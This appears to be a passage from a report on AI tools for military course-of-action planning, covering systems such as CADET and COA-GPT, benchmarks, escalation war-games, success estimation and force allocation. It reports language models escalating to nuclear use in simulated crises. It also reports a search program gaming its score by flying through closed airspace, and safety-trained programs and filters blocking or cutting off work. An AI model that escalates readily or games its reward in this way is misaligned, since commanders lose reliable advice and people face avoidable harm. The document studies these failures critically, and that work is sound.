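The evaluation of CADET was unusually careful for its day. Kott and colleagues had CADET plan five brigade-sized attacks from past exercises for which they had the staffs' handwritten plans. A retired officer changed 2 or 3 per cent of CADET's entries. The team then made two versions of each plan, one that looked handmade and one that looked computer-made, and added spelling mistakes to some of CADET's plans. Nine judges, nearly all serving or recently retired senior officers, each graded four plans from different scenarios without knowing whether a staff or CADET had produced them.

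CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human staffs' plans 4.4 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant typical current quality. A CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, nearly all of it editing, not counting the time to enter the commander's sketch. The staffs' plans took about 16 person-hours, an estimate based on similar exercises because nobody had recorded the actual hours.

The speed advantage is convincing, but equal quality is less certain. With 36 reviews and grades that varied by about two points around the average, the study could easily have missed a real difference of one point. The judges also graded the plans on paper, without seeing them carried out. In a later trial at Fort Leavenworth, two teams of eight officers planned the same operation, one with CADET and related tools and one by hand. The assisted team finished much sooner with a plan of comparable quality, but a comparison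 of two teams is weak evidence.

Officers had trouble reading CADET's timetables even though the layout was standard, a finding that is still relevant. Kott and colleagues suspected that people can use such a table as shorthand for their own thinking but find it much less helpful for following someone else's.

### Asking a language model

COA-GPT, the experimental Army tool that soldiers tried in July 2026, was first built to produce the rough plan that CADET needed from a commander. Goecks and Waytowich built the original version at the Army Research Laboratory and described it in *COA-GPT* (2024). The user describes the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit, and can add a map image. The prompt also contains excerpts from doctrine, a template for the answer and a list of permitted commands. The language model, which was GPT-4 Turbo in that version, needs no further training.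 It returns a named plan with a short explanation and one command for each unit, and the user can ask for changes in plain language.

COA-GPT's prompt tells the model to explain why its plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the Army's five tests for a course of action. It covers the fifth, completeness, by requiring a command for every unit. But COA-GPT could write that a plan was feasible without calculating anything to check it, whereas ARAKNID calculates whether an aircraft can get home.

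Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy seventeen enemy units and seize an objective. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. Even without human comments, the text-only version outscored programs that had learned by trial and error, the best of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version of COA-GPT produced its plans in seconds and came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score.

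COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, probably because each unit received a single order at the start and followed it to the end, while the human expert and the trained programs could adjust throughout the battle. The enemy followed a script and defended fixed positions. Some of the improvement after human comments was due to the person who wrote them, who gave COA-GPT specific instructions, such as to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft and to split most of the remaining force in two and attack the artillery.

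The scoring is also questionable. A plan gained ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and lost ten for each friendly one, so trading units one for one left the score unchanged. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, uses COA-GPT as a case study in the dangers of relying on such numbers. He recalls the body counts of the Vietnam War, which units inflated to please their superiors and which didn't measure the enemy's determination. He doesn't object to metrics as such, and neither does *WARBENCH* (2026), which argues that evaluations of military language models mostly measure tactical success and neglect legal and ethical limits.

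Language models have become much better at planning since GPT-4 Turbo. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new problems based on an international planning competition and used a program to verify the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best specialised planning software solved 234. The results overturned the conclusion of influential earlier studies that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. The models did worse when the researchers replaced meaningful words with arbitrary symbols, so they were relying partly on what the words suggested, but Gemini remained competitive.

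A competition problem states everything the planner needs, but military planners have to work out what matters from a pile of documents, and the models are much weaker at this. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis. Each of ten invented crises came with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory, and experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the resulting briefs. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 62 per cent.

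| What the brief had to contain | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| A conclusion drawn from several facts | 49% |
| A judgement that no document stated | 33% |

Six in ten failures were omissions. In one crisis, the documents included a table naming seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times in its brief but referred only to "willing regional partners". The models were good at repeating the constraints on an operation but bad at anticipating what the commander would need to know before deciding. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve the briefs. Allowing longer briefs did help, so the 3,000-word limit explains some of the gaps. Separately, Claude Fable 5.1's safety filters cut off nine briefs partway through.

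The 62 per cent figure is hard to interpret because no human staff wrote briefs for the same crises. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also used another language model to grade the briefs, and checked its grades against those of four trained planners, who often disagreed with one another. Still, the pattern of omissions should worry a headquarters more than the overall score. A reviewer can notice a wrong travel time in a rescue plan, but may overlook that a fluent plan never mentions the patient.

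No one has yet shown how well these models plan against an opponent who adapts. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026) improves on COA-GPT's scripted enemy by providing a synthetic one that searches for effective replies, but its developers have not yet run live language models against it or had experts validate it.

### Escalation in simulated crises

A generator that tends to propose force narrows a commander's choice before any ranking begins. Much of the concern goes back to a 2024 experiment by Rivera and others, in which five language models ran fictional countries for fourteen simulated days. All five escalated, at times suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and others found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, and that stronger reasoning did not prevent it.

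In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of those with a time limit. Payne cautions that this effect is hard to isolate because the deadlines came with particular scenarios. The result is still relevant to planning, since commanders often need advice when time is short.

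But these models were playing leaders who wanted to win, whereas a decision-support system gives advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested a role closer to that by asking eight models to recommend one of several fixed options to a government. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using them ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Gemini advised against any escalation most often, in 58 per cent of its answers.

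It is impossible to say whether that is too aggressive, because Jensen and colleagues had no recommendations from human experts for comparison. Lamparth and others did have them in an earlier war-game about the United States and China, and found that language models could be more aggressive than the experts. The fixed options in Jensen and colleagues' study also excluded things a real adviser might suggest, such as a conditional offer or a request for more information.

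Inconsistent answers are a more definite problem. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a staff could get a different recommendation by asking again. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of recommendations to North Korea and 10 per cent of those to the United States. That may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, but a difference between languages would be harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) explores whether the language of the prompt can strengthen restraint, and Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason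 in Japanese than in English.

The main objection to the alarm about language models escalating conflicts is that users can reduce the escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its answers, reduced the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to consider de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

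They are right that a badly configured model is a poor basis for a ban. However, they tested one model in one scenario, ten times per setting, and the simulated countries still escalated, only less. The experiment also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the calmer advice might have been worse. If their remedy, an instruction of fewer than fifty words, can more than halve the escalation score, whoever writes the prompt has considerable influence over how risky the commander's options are. The commander should approve the prompt's wording, like the criteria for comparing plans.

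The experiments show that whether language models favour escalation depends on the model, its role and the wording of the request. Most of the experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced. A headquarters would have to test the system it uses, with its own prompts, and ask each question several times.

### Combining the families

The three approaches fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a design that does so across several domains, including land, sea, air and cyberspace. Their worked example is a battalion's operation on the ground. Park works for South Korea's defence ministry and Kim for its defence research agency. Their system would follow the usual planning steps:

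1. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the stated tasks, the purpose and the implied tasks. Other models add information from images, sensors and reports.
2. A template of enemy doctrine supplies a first guess at where the enemy is. In this template, command posts sit on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery sits behind hills. The software adjusts the template to the real terrain and adds confirmed sightings, and a generative model estimates the positions of units that nobody has seen. The map shows sightings in solid lines and estimates in dashed ones.
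3. The system generates COAs from the available routes, the friendly forces and the estimated enemy positions.
4. An AI war-game plays each COA against the most likely enemy plan.
5. The system ranks the COAs by chance of success, expected damage and reliability, and explains its reasons. A human commander decides.

This division of labour is sensible because a language model is the natural choice for reading orders, templates keep the enemy's positions consistent with doctrine, and the war-game supplies the opponent that ARAKNID lacked. Park, Shim and Kim also prefer separate components to a single model that turns raw data into a plan, because staff can then see where a conclusion came from.

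The design has not been tested in experiments, and the paper is too optimistic in places. It claims that current AI can generate every possible COA once it has the routes, forces and enemy positions, but ARAKNID had a fixed playbook and still needed pruning to finish in time. Testing each plan only against the most likely enemy plan is also risky, because a war-game is partly meant to show what happens if the enemy chooses the most dangerous one instead.

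*AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (Harradon, Golan and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learned by trial and error in a version of StarCraft II that the researchers had extended with naval and undersea forces. They restricted the program to a set of meaningful actions that people had defined, which greatly reduced the number of options it had to explore and made the resulting plans easier to interpret.

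Mission analysis, the first stage of the larger design, is probably the weakest. Park, Shim and Kim say it requires more precision than any other stage, because mistakes there lead to flawed plans. Yet the best model in MA-Bench got 62 per cent of the items right on this task. If the language model overlooks the sentence about the patient, the later stages will treat the helicopter as available, and the war-game will test a plan to send it for the crew. A staff officer who compares the extracted tasks with the original order could catch the omission in a few minutes, before the software generates any plans.

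## Estimating the chance of mission success

Once a staff has several candidate plans, the commander will want to know how likely each is to work. Software can display an estimate such as 77 per cent, but the figure looks the same whether it came from thousands of simulated missions or from one officer's guess.

### What the number can mean

A *simulated frequency* is the share of simulated runs in which the plan succeeds. The software might run the plan 200 times, varying the weather and the enemy's positions. A *formula* calculates the chance of success directly from inputs such as the size of each force. *Combat Models and Historical Data*, an early study of the American Civil War, developed one based only on each army's ability to keep fighting after losing a given fraction of its strength. A *learned score* comes from a program trained on past or simulated missions, and it should not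 be read as a probability until it has been compared with results. A *staff judgement* is an experienced officer's estimate, and Army planners have mostly relied on these. Dominguez, McDermott and Brown (2020), in *Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-enabled Course of Action Wargaming*, describe the analysis of courses of action as manual and "largely subjective".

A plan's viability is separate from its chance of success. A boat with enough fuel for the return trip has a viable plan, but a hostile patrol may still stop it. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) describes software that plans simulated air strikes and treats the two separately. Before a mission begins, some of the programs reject any strike route that crosses closed airspace, which they can check against a map. Whether an aircraft gets shot down depends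 partly on luck, so the software can only estimate that risk.

An estimated chance of success also depends on how accurate the model is. Running the helicopter plan 10,000 times in a simulator can reduce the sampling error to within a percentage point, but the estimate can still be wrong by thirty points, perhaps because the simulated fog always lifts within an hour. Park, Shim and Kim therefore propose showing commanders a plan's reliability separately from its chance of success.

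Someone also has to define success, because a plan can be safe without achieving the mission's goal. In one of Bagci and colleagues' scenarios, two programs chose plans that broke no safety limit in 200 test missions but also destroyed no targets. In the stranded crew example, this would be like a helicopter returning safely every time without rescuing anyone.

### Three steps of a rescue

Suppose the staff breaks the helicopter rescue into steps and gives each a chance of success (the numbers are invented): 0.95 for locating the crew, 0.90 for reaching them and 0.90 for extracting them. If the steps are independent, so that trouble with one reveals nothing about the others, the chances multiply:

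0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.77

But fog that keeps the helicopter from reaching the beach would also keep it from lifting anyone off. If weather is the only thing that can stop either step, reaching and extracting always succeed or fail together, and the helicopter has one hurdle to clear where the first calculation counted two:

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

Both calculations follow the same rule, which multiplies the chance of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded:

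P(success) = P(locate) × P(reach, if located) × P(extract, if reached)

A staff should therefore ask the pilot, "If you get there, how likely are you to get them aboard?" The answer is 0.90 if the steps are independent and 1 if the weather determines every outcome. If nobody knows how the steps are linked, the three separate figures only narrow the overall chance to between 0.75 (if the failures never coincide) and 0.90 (if they coincide as much as possible).

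The estimated 0.855 chance of success is also an average over the weather. It assumes a one-in-ten chance of fog, with a 0.95 chance of success in clear weather and none in fog. A commander who can already see fog needs the estimate for fog, which is zero. A boat that can sail in fog would raise the overall figure. Neither calculation covers the patient at the hospital, although the commander's intent did.

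### Placing a Swedish battalion

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish Defence Research Agency program for positioning the platoons of a mechanised battalion. The test case is an enemy advance across Rådmansö, on the Swedish coast. Fourteen boxes on the map mark places where the sides might fight, and sixteen platoons could occupy them in about two billion billion ways. The program starts with 256 varied placements and keeps altering the better ones, so it has to evaluate only about 4,500 placements for ten platoons.

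It evaluates a placement by playing out the battle:

1. The defending platoons drive to their boxes at 30 km/h, and the enemy platoons advance along fixed routes.
2. When the sides meet, their arrival times determine the posture, for instance a deliberate attack on a deliberate defence, or a meeting engagement in which neither side has prepared.
3. The program compares the two forces' combat values. An American infantry battalion in Bradley vehicles counts as 1.0, and an enemy one in BMP-3s as 0.65. A table from US Army staff-college material gives each side's losses for that force ratio and posture, and the program repeats the step until one side is down to 30 per cent of its original value, which eliminates it.
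4. Published advance rates determine how long the fight lasts.
5. If the defenders win, the program tries up to forty onward moves per surviving platoon and follows the best.

It then scores the whole battle, and the lowest score is the best:

score = enemy strength left + 0.2 × own strength lost − 0.1 × enemy strength lost

In the tests, the defenders needed seven platoons to halt an enemy force of sixteen. A search with ten platoons took about seven and a half minutes on twelve processor cores. The program also sorts similar placements into groups and shows the best of each, so the commander can choose between distinct plans. With seven platoons, only two of the 51 groups contained a winning placement, so a small mistake in placing the platoons could lose the battle.

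These results show that the search is fast enough for some decisions during a battle and finds placements that win under the simulation's rules. They don't give a probability of winning, because the score is in units of combat value and two forces that meet in the same strength and posture always suffer the same losses. An analyst could estimate that probability by rerunning the best placement with different enemy routes, arrival times and loss rates, and counting how often the defence held. The simulation also ignores terrain and weather, which strongly affect where a battalion should be placed.

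### Improving the commander's own plan

According to *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* (2020), staffs that war-game by hand leave many assumptions untested and have time for very few alternatives. The US Army's prototype AI Course of Action Recommender starts with the commander's existing plan and one enemy plan. It changes something in the commander's plan, runs a combat simulation to see whether the result improves, and repeats. It tries only changes that make sense in Army doctrine, which keeps the running time manageable.

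In the next version, which the defence news outlet C4ISRNET described in 2021, soldiers set their objectives and priorities, and a graph compares each variation's performance with the original plan's. The user can play back any variation like a video, pausing to see where units move and how they fight. Pete Schwartz, who worked on the tool at the research organisation MITRE, said users could then decide whether to trust the simulation in that instance.

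Over the previous year, the tool had shown that it could find improvements in commanders' plans. C4ISRNET does not report how large they were, and the same simulation was used to find the changes and to evaluate them. That is a reasonable way to test the search method, but it is only weak evidence that a plan would work. Watching a playback of the simulation helps somewhat, because an officer would notice trucks crossing a river where there is no bridge. The officer would probably not notice that the simulated artillery destroys a fifth too many trucks.

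Dominguez and colleagues interviewed six Army war-gaming instructors and listed what planners needed, including seeing the different ways an enemy could react and how likely each enemy plan was. A tool that tests changes against only one enemy plan can't show either.

### How the estimate goes wrong

Both programs adjust the friendly plan while the enemy's plan stays the same. The more closely a search fits a plan to one enemy plan, the worse the friendly plan may do against another. For example, a boat route that passes a hundred metres from the patrol's expected position gets a perfect score, but its score could drop if the patrol moves.

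The obvious remedy is an opponent who also makes choices, and several organisations are trying to build one with AI. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool* (Chance, Pender and colleagues) proposes software that predicts the enemy's response to a friendly plan. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes war-games in which a human or a language model can play any role. The developers want decision-makers to be able to run the games many times on a personal computer. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that American service members are due to fight simulated battles against an AI-controlled adversary.

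A simulated war-game is a poor test of a plan if the AI plays the enemy unrealistically. *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026) discusses the tendency of some language models to escalate readily in crisis games. If the simulated enemy does the same, a thousand games would give a precise estimate of how the plan fares against an unrealistic opponent. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the US Air Force's studies and analysis office, expects AI to help simulate both sides in future war-games. But he acknowledged that adversaries may think differently and that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

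The rules inside the simulator are another source of error, and analysts have complained about them for half a century. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes a recommendation in a 1975 RAND study to move talent from building models to empirical work. In *The Base of Sand Problem* (RAND, 1991), Davis and Blumenthal called the Defense Department's way of developing and using combat models "fatally flawed". The Dupuy Institute also found "no proven validity" in the force ratios that an Army manual offered to planners. The institute has an interest in the argument because it has its own combat model, but anyone can check whether a manual cites evidence for its ratios.

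The Swedish program's loss table shows how such numbers can mislead. In a deliberate defence, the attackers lose 65 per cent when the defenders have twice their combat value, but only 30 per cent when the defenders have three times their value. The defenders lose 10 per cent in both cases. No officer would expect reinforcing the defenders to halve the attackers' losses. Staff using the table by hand might disregard the anomaly, but a program that evaluates thousands of placements can exploit it by keeping a platoon out of a fight where it would help.

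Search programs also exploit gaps in the scoring. Bagci and colleagues trained one program purely to maximise a score that rewarded destroyed targets and surviving aircraft. It scored higher than any other program they tested, but broke a safety limit in 44 per cent of its test missions. Three quarters of those violations were flights through closed airspace, which the score did not penalise and where the routes were slightly better.

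The plan with the best simulated results will usually look better than it is, even if the simulator is faultless. Suppose 4,500 plans each have a true success rate of 70 per cent, and the software runs each one twenty times. Three or four can be expected to succeed all twenty times by luck, and the software would recommend one of these as nearly certain to succeed. Running the leading plan again on new cases corrects this overestimate, and Bagci and colleagues did so with 200 new cases per scenario. However, new cases from the same simulator don't correct for a faulty loss table. For that, the staff needs a second simulator built on different assumptions, or an experienced officer who asks why the leading plan did best.

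Any method that estimates the chance of success by counting simulated outcomes can easily miss rare events. If a disaster ruins one mission in a thousand, there is an 82 per cent chance that it never appears in 200 runs. Dan O'Neill, an engineer on the Army recommender, gave C4ISRNET the example of a possible but very unlikely cyberattack that takes down an entire operation at once. His team considered imitating cyber and electronic attacks by reducing units' combat power or the range of their systems, but that would not represent a force that stops working altogether. A better approach is to simulate the disaster deliberately, estimate its likelihood separately, and report both the simulated result and the likelihood.

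Absence of failure is weaker evidence than it appears, even for risks that are not especially rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a plan fails at most 5 per cent of the time, a tester needs 59 trials without a failure, because 59 is the lowest power at which 0.95 falls below 0.05. A fast simulator can easily run that many trials, but real rescues don't provide them. Park, Logie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Peering Through the Fog of War* that simulations for this purpose must run much faster than real time. The simulator that Bagci and colleagues used simulated half an hour of flight in three or four seconds.

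### Checking forecasts against results

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the plans given a 70 per cent chance succeed, and likewise for every other figure. Checking this means grouping many forecasts by the chance they gave and counting the successes in each group. A common summary is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

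Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the forecast chance of success, and o is 1 if the mission succeeded and 0 if it failed. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters improve their score by telling good plans from bad ones as well as by being well calibrated. Both matter because a staff that gave every plan the long-run average success rate would be well calibrated but couldn't help anyone choose between the boat and the helicopter.

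Suppose one staff believes the rescue steps are independent and forecasts a 0.77 chance of success, while another attributes every failure to the weather and forecasts 0.855. Ten similar rescues take place.

| Rescues that succeed | Score for 0.77 | Score for 0.855 | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.161 | 0.163 | 0.77, barely |
| 9 of 10 | 0.107 | 0.092 | 0.855 |

The outcome of a single rescue is enough to change which of the two forecasts looks more accurate. Telling them apart reliably would take well over a hundred rescues, and only dozens are on record. The recorded rescues are also a biased sample, because commanders carry out the plans that looked best and change them during the mission.

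Historians have assembled larger collections of battles. The Dupuy Institute tested the old rule of thumb about three attackers to one defender against a database of 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and another of 675 division-level engagements from 1904 to 1991. Far fewer remain when an analyst keeps only those that resemble the battle being planned, and none involved today's drones. The institute has also checked its own combat model by entering battalion-level battles from the First World War onwards, with the forces exactly as they were laid out, and comparing the predicted winners with the real ones. Schubert and colleagues did not test their program this way, though it would be a natural next step.

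Bagci and colleagues calibrated their risk estimates against a simulator. Their most cautious program trained five models to predict the risk of each plan, and accepted a plan only if the highest of the five predictions was 5 per cent or less. It then used the last quarter of the training missions to check this cut-off. In one scenario, 21 of 400 missions rated acceptable broke a limit, slightly more than 5 per cent, so the program lowered its cut-off to a predicted risk of 1.3 per cent. Across all the final tests, its recommended plans broke a limit in 16 of 3,000 missions. This is good evidence that software can learn how risky a plan is in a given simulator. Whether real aircraft would survive at the same rate depends on how realistic the simulator is, and the study used only one.

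A headquarters can gather evidence faster on the parts of a forecast than on the whole. Every training flight tests a predicted arrival time, and every exercise at sea tests a predicted fuel state. Hundreds of such checks would show whether the estimated 0.90 probability of reaching the crew is roughly right. They would provide much less evidence about the patrol, and the staff would still have to judge how much the steps depend on one another.

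### Showing the uncertainty

Bagci and colleagues recommend reporting the violation rate for each scenario, with an upper bound, because an average can conceal a high rate in the scenario the commander is about to face. Two of the programs they trained to keep the average violation rate below 5 per cent had rates of 3.4 and 3.9 per cent over all five scenarios, but 17.0 and 19.5 per cent in one scenario. The upper bound is useful because even a record of no violations in 200 missions is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5 per cent.

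For the rescue, a display might look like this, with invented figures and the assumption that weather alone decides whether the helicopter can reach and extract the crew:

| Question | Helicopter plan |
|---|---|
| Can it be flown as written? | Yes, with fuel for 20 minutes at the scene |
| Chance of recovering the crew in clear weather | About 95 in 100 |
| Chance in fog | Close to zero |
| Chance of fog | About 10 in 100 |
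| Source of the figures | Two pilots' judgement and this morning's forecast |
| Left out | The patrol changing its route; the hospital's patient |

The table gives no overall figure, but a commander who wants one can be told "about 85 in 100, if the weather forecast is right". Printing 85.5 per cent would suggest more precision than two pilots' judgement can support. Where the figures come from a simulator, the display should also give the number of runs and the range of results under different assumptions about the enemy. The Swedish program already does something similar by charting the best, middle and worst scores within each group of similar placements. If the best placement in a group wins and the worst loses badly, the plan depends on getting the details right.

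Software may also recommend doing nothing, and the commander should be able to see why. In two of Bagci and colleagues' five scenarios, a plan existed that destroyed targets and broke no limit in 200 test missions, but the programs trained to respect the limits usually kept the aircraft away from the target. They often settled on staying away because early attempts went badly, before they had found the safe plan and flown it enough times to learn that it was safe. The software gives the same advice to stay at home whether every plan is too dangerous or no plan has passed enough trials yet, and running the simulator for another hour would help only in the second case.

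## Allocating scarce forces and supplies

A 77 per cent chance of recovering the crew justifies sending the helicopter only if nobody else has a better use for it. The field hospital has asked for the same helicopter for an evacuation, so the staff has to plan the two missions together.

### Two craft and two tasks

Suppose the staff estimates each craft's chance of success at each task. The numbers are invented, and the helicopter's 0.77 is the earlier estimate, calculated as if the steps of the rescue were independent.

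| | Rescue the crew | Evacuate the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Boat | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The helicopter is the better craft for both tasks. If separate teams plan the two missions and each ranks its own options, both will recommend the helicopter, and the commander can follow only one of them. Sending the helicopter for the patient and the boat for the crew gives an expected 0.70 + 0.75 = 1.45 successes. Giving the helicopter the task it does best, which is going for the crew, leaves the patient to the boat and lowers the expected number to 0.77 + 0.30 = 1.07.

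The difference comes from opportunity cost, which is what a force can no longer do elsewhere once it takes on a task. Using the helicopter rather than the boat to rescue the crew raises that mission's chance of success by 0.07 but lowers the patient mission's by 0.45. Neither team's ranking shows this tradeoff, because each covers only one mission. With two craft and two tasks, a staff can find the best assignment by comparing these differences and sending the helicopter to the mission where using the boat instead would reduce the chance of success more.

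The answer holds even if some of the estimates are badly wrong. If the helicopter were certain to recover the crew, sending it there would still yield only 1.30 expected successes. The helicopter should take over the rescue only if the boat's chance of completing it fell from 0.70 to below 0.32. A staff with an hour to spare should therefore use it to check the boat plan. The same fog could threaten both missions without changing the answer, because expected successes add even when the outcomes are linked.

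The value of each task could change the answer. The sum gives the crew and the patient equal weight, but the helicopter should go for the crew if the commander considers their rescue more than about 6.4 times as important as the patient (0.45 divided by 0.07). A commander who simply counted lives would send the boat for a crew of six and the helicopter for a crew of seven.

### The general problem

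In symbols, let *V*ⱼ be the value of task *j* and *p*ᵢⱼ the chance that asset *i* accomplishes it. The decision *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if asset *i* gets task *j*, and 0 if not. The staff wants to

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ *V*ⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

subject to

Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every asset (no asset does two tasks)

Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every task (no task gets two assets)

Other limits are easy to add. For example, if the boat lacks the fuel to reach the hospital, the planner sets that *x* to 0.

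Few military problems are as simple as matching twenty assets to twenty tasks, one to each. Even that allows about 2.4 billion billion complete assignments, but the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one without trying them all. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the problem's size, so doubling the size means about eight times the work.

### When assets have to combine

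Two assets sent to the same task are usually worth less than the sum of their separate chances. The standard military version is the weapon-target assignment problem, in which a defender divides weapons among incoming targets. As Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, set it out, the aim is to minimise the expected value of the targets that survive:

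Σⱼ *V*ⱼ Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

The product is the chance that every weapon sent at target *j* misses, assuming the misses are independent. The same formula works for a rescue. If both craft go for the crew, the chance that both fail is 0.23 × 0.30, or about 0.07, so the chance of success is 0.93. The boat alone would have a 0.70 chance of success, but as the second craft it adds only 0.16. A planner can therefore no longer assign a value to an asset before knowing which others will be sent.

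This makes the problem NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Typical cases have become much easier to solve, though. Newer methods choose among "patterns", each a complete set of weapons for one target, instead of deciding on each weapon separately as older methods did. There are far too many patterns to list, so the solver starts with a few and adds another only if a calculation shows that it could improve the plan. On a desktop computer, one such method solved a case with 200 weapons and 200 targets in 0.3 seconds, using 1,215 patterns. Pytlak and colleagues write that solving the original formulation takes at least several tens of minutes at that size, and that recent methods can handle more than 10,000 targets and weapons.

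Some tasks need a minimum number of assets, and assigning fewer achieves nothing. *Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Aziz, Chan and colleagues, 2021) studies how to complete as many such tasks as possible within a budget. If there are enough robots for every task, a computer can quickly find the allocation that uses the least of the budget. If there are too few and each task needs three or more, the planner must also choose which tasks to abandon. This makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. For tasks needing three robots each, the paper's simple greedy rule guarantees only a quarter of the greatest possible number of completed tasks, though it will often do better.

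Aziz and colleagues also corrected an earlier paper's assumption that the best single pairing always belongs to at least one best overall assignment. The rescue is a counterexample, because the best single pairing in the table, the helicopter with the crew, isn't part of the best assignment.

### When tasks affect one another

A helicopter that delivers the patient first may have too little fuel left to reach the crew, and a boat can't collect people whom nobody has found yet. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Cooperation with Task Precedence Relationships* (2022) models these dependencies between tasks as a graph in which doing one task badly reduces the reward for the tasks that depend on it. Finding the best plan is again NP-hard, but treating the robots as a flow through the graph produces approximate plans efficiently.

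How one task is done can also limit the options for another. For example, if the rescue can go by air or by sea, choosing air changes which evacuation plans remain possible. *Resource-Aware Adaptation of Heterogeneous Strategies for Coalition Formation* (2021) presents a method that chooses the strategy and the robots for each task in a single calculation. The method consistently beat the alternatives tested, including in StarCraft II battles and a disaster-response exercise with robots. This suggests that a headquarters should not let each team settle on its preferred course of action before checking whether there are enough aircraft for all of them.

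### When new demands arrive

The best assignment of weapons to targets can become a poor one within an hour. In principle, a planner could work out the best response to every possible situation in advance, but 100 targets, each of which may or may not survive, produce about 10³⁰ situations. Approximate versions of this approach have taken several hours to solve problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 targets.

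Pytlak and colleagues use a shortcut called receding horizon control. The software plans every time interval up to the end of the battle, assuming the known targets will still be there. The defender carries out only the first interval's assignments and observes the result, and the software then replans from the new position. Their experiments indicate that this works well, and it resembles what a sensible staff already does. However, the calculation includes only targets that have already appeared, so it doesn't deliberately hold anything in reserve.

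The usual rule in military medical evacuation is to send the closest available helicopter, but doing so may leave its area uncovered when the next call comes. *Digital Simulations to Enhance Military Medical Evacuation Decision-Making* (2025) reports that this trade-off between speed and coverage regularly challenges students on a military evacuation course. Robbins et al., in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for the Aeromedical Evacuation Dispatching Problem*, found that a policy that accounts for likely future calls did 9.2 to 12.4 per cent better than the closest-available rule in three modelled regions. Graves, Jenkins and Robbins (2021), in *Analyzing the Impact of Triage Classification Errors on Military Medical Evacuation*, found a gain of only 2.18 per cent over current practice in a scenario set in Azerbaijan.

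All these results come from models, and the benefit evidently depends on the scenario. If the benefit is 2 per cent, a headquarters might reasonably keep a rule that everyone can apply without a computer, but keeping it would be harder to justify if the benefit is 12 per cent. Research on the running example's combination of aircraft and boats is recent. *Semi-Markovian Planning to Coordinate Aerial and Maritime Medical Evacuation Platforms* (2024) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first work to apply this kind of planning to both.

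### Three days to plan a day of flying

The 72-hour joint air tasking cycle, which decides what every aircraft in a campaign will do on a given day, is probably the largest routine allocation problem in the US military. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use it as one of their two case studies and identify the stages where software could help.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Main product | What software might do |
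|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Air operations directive | Not examined |
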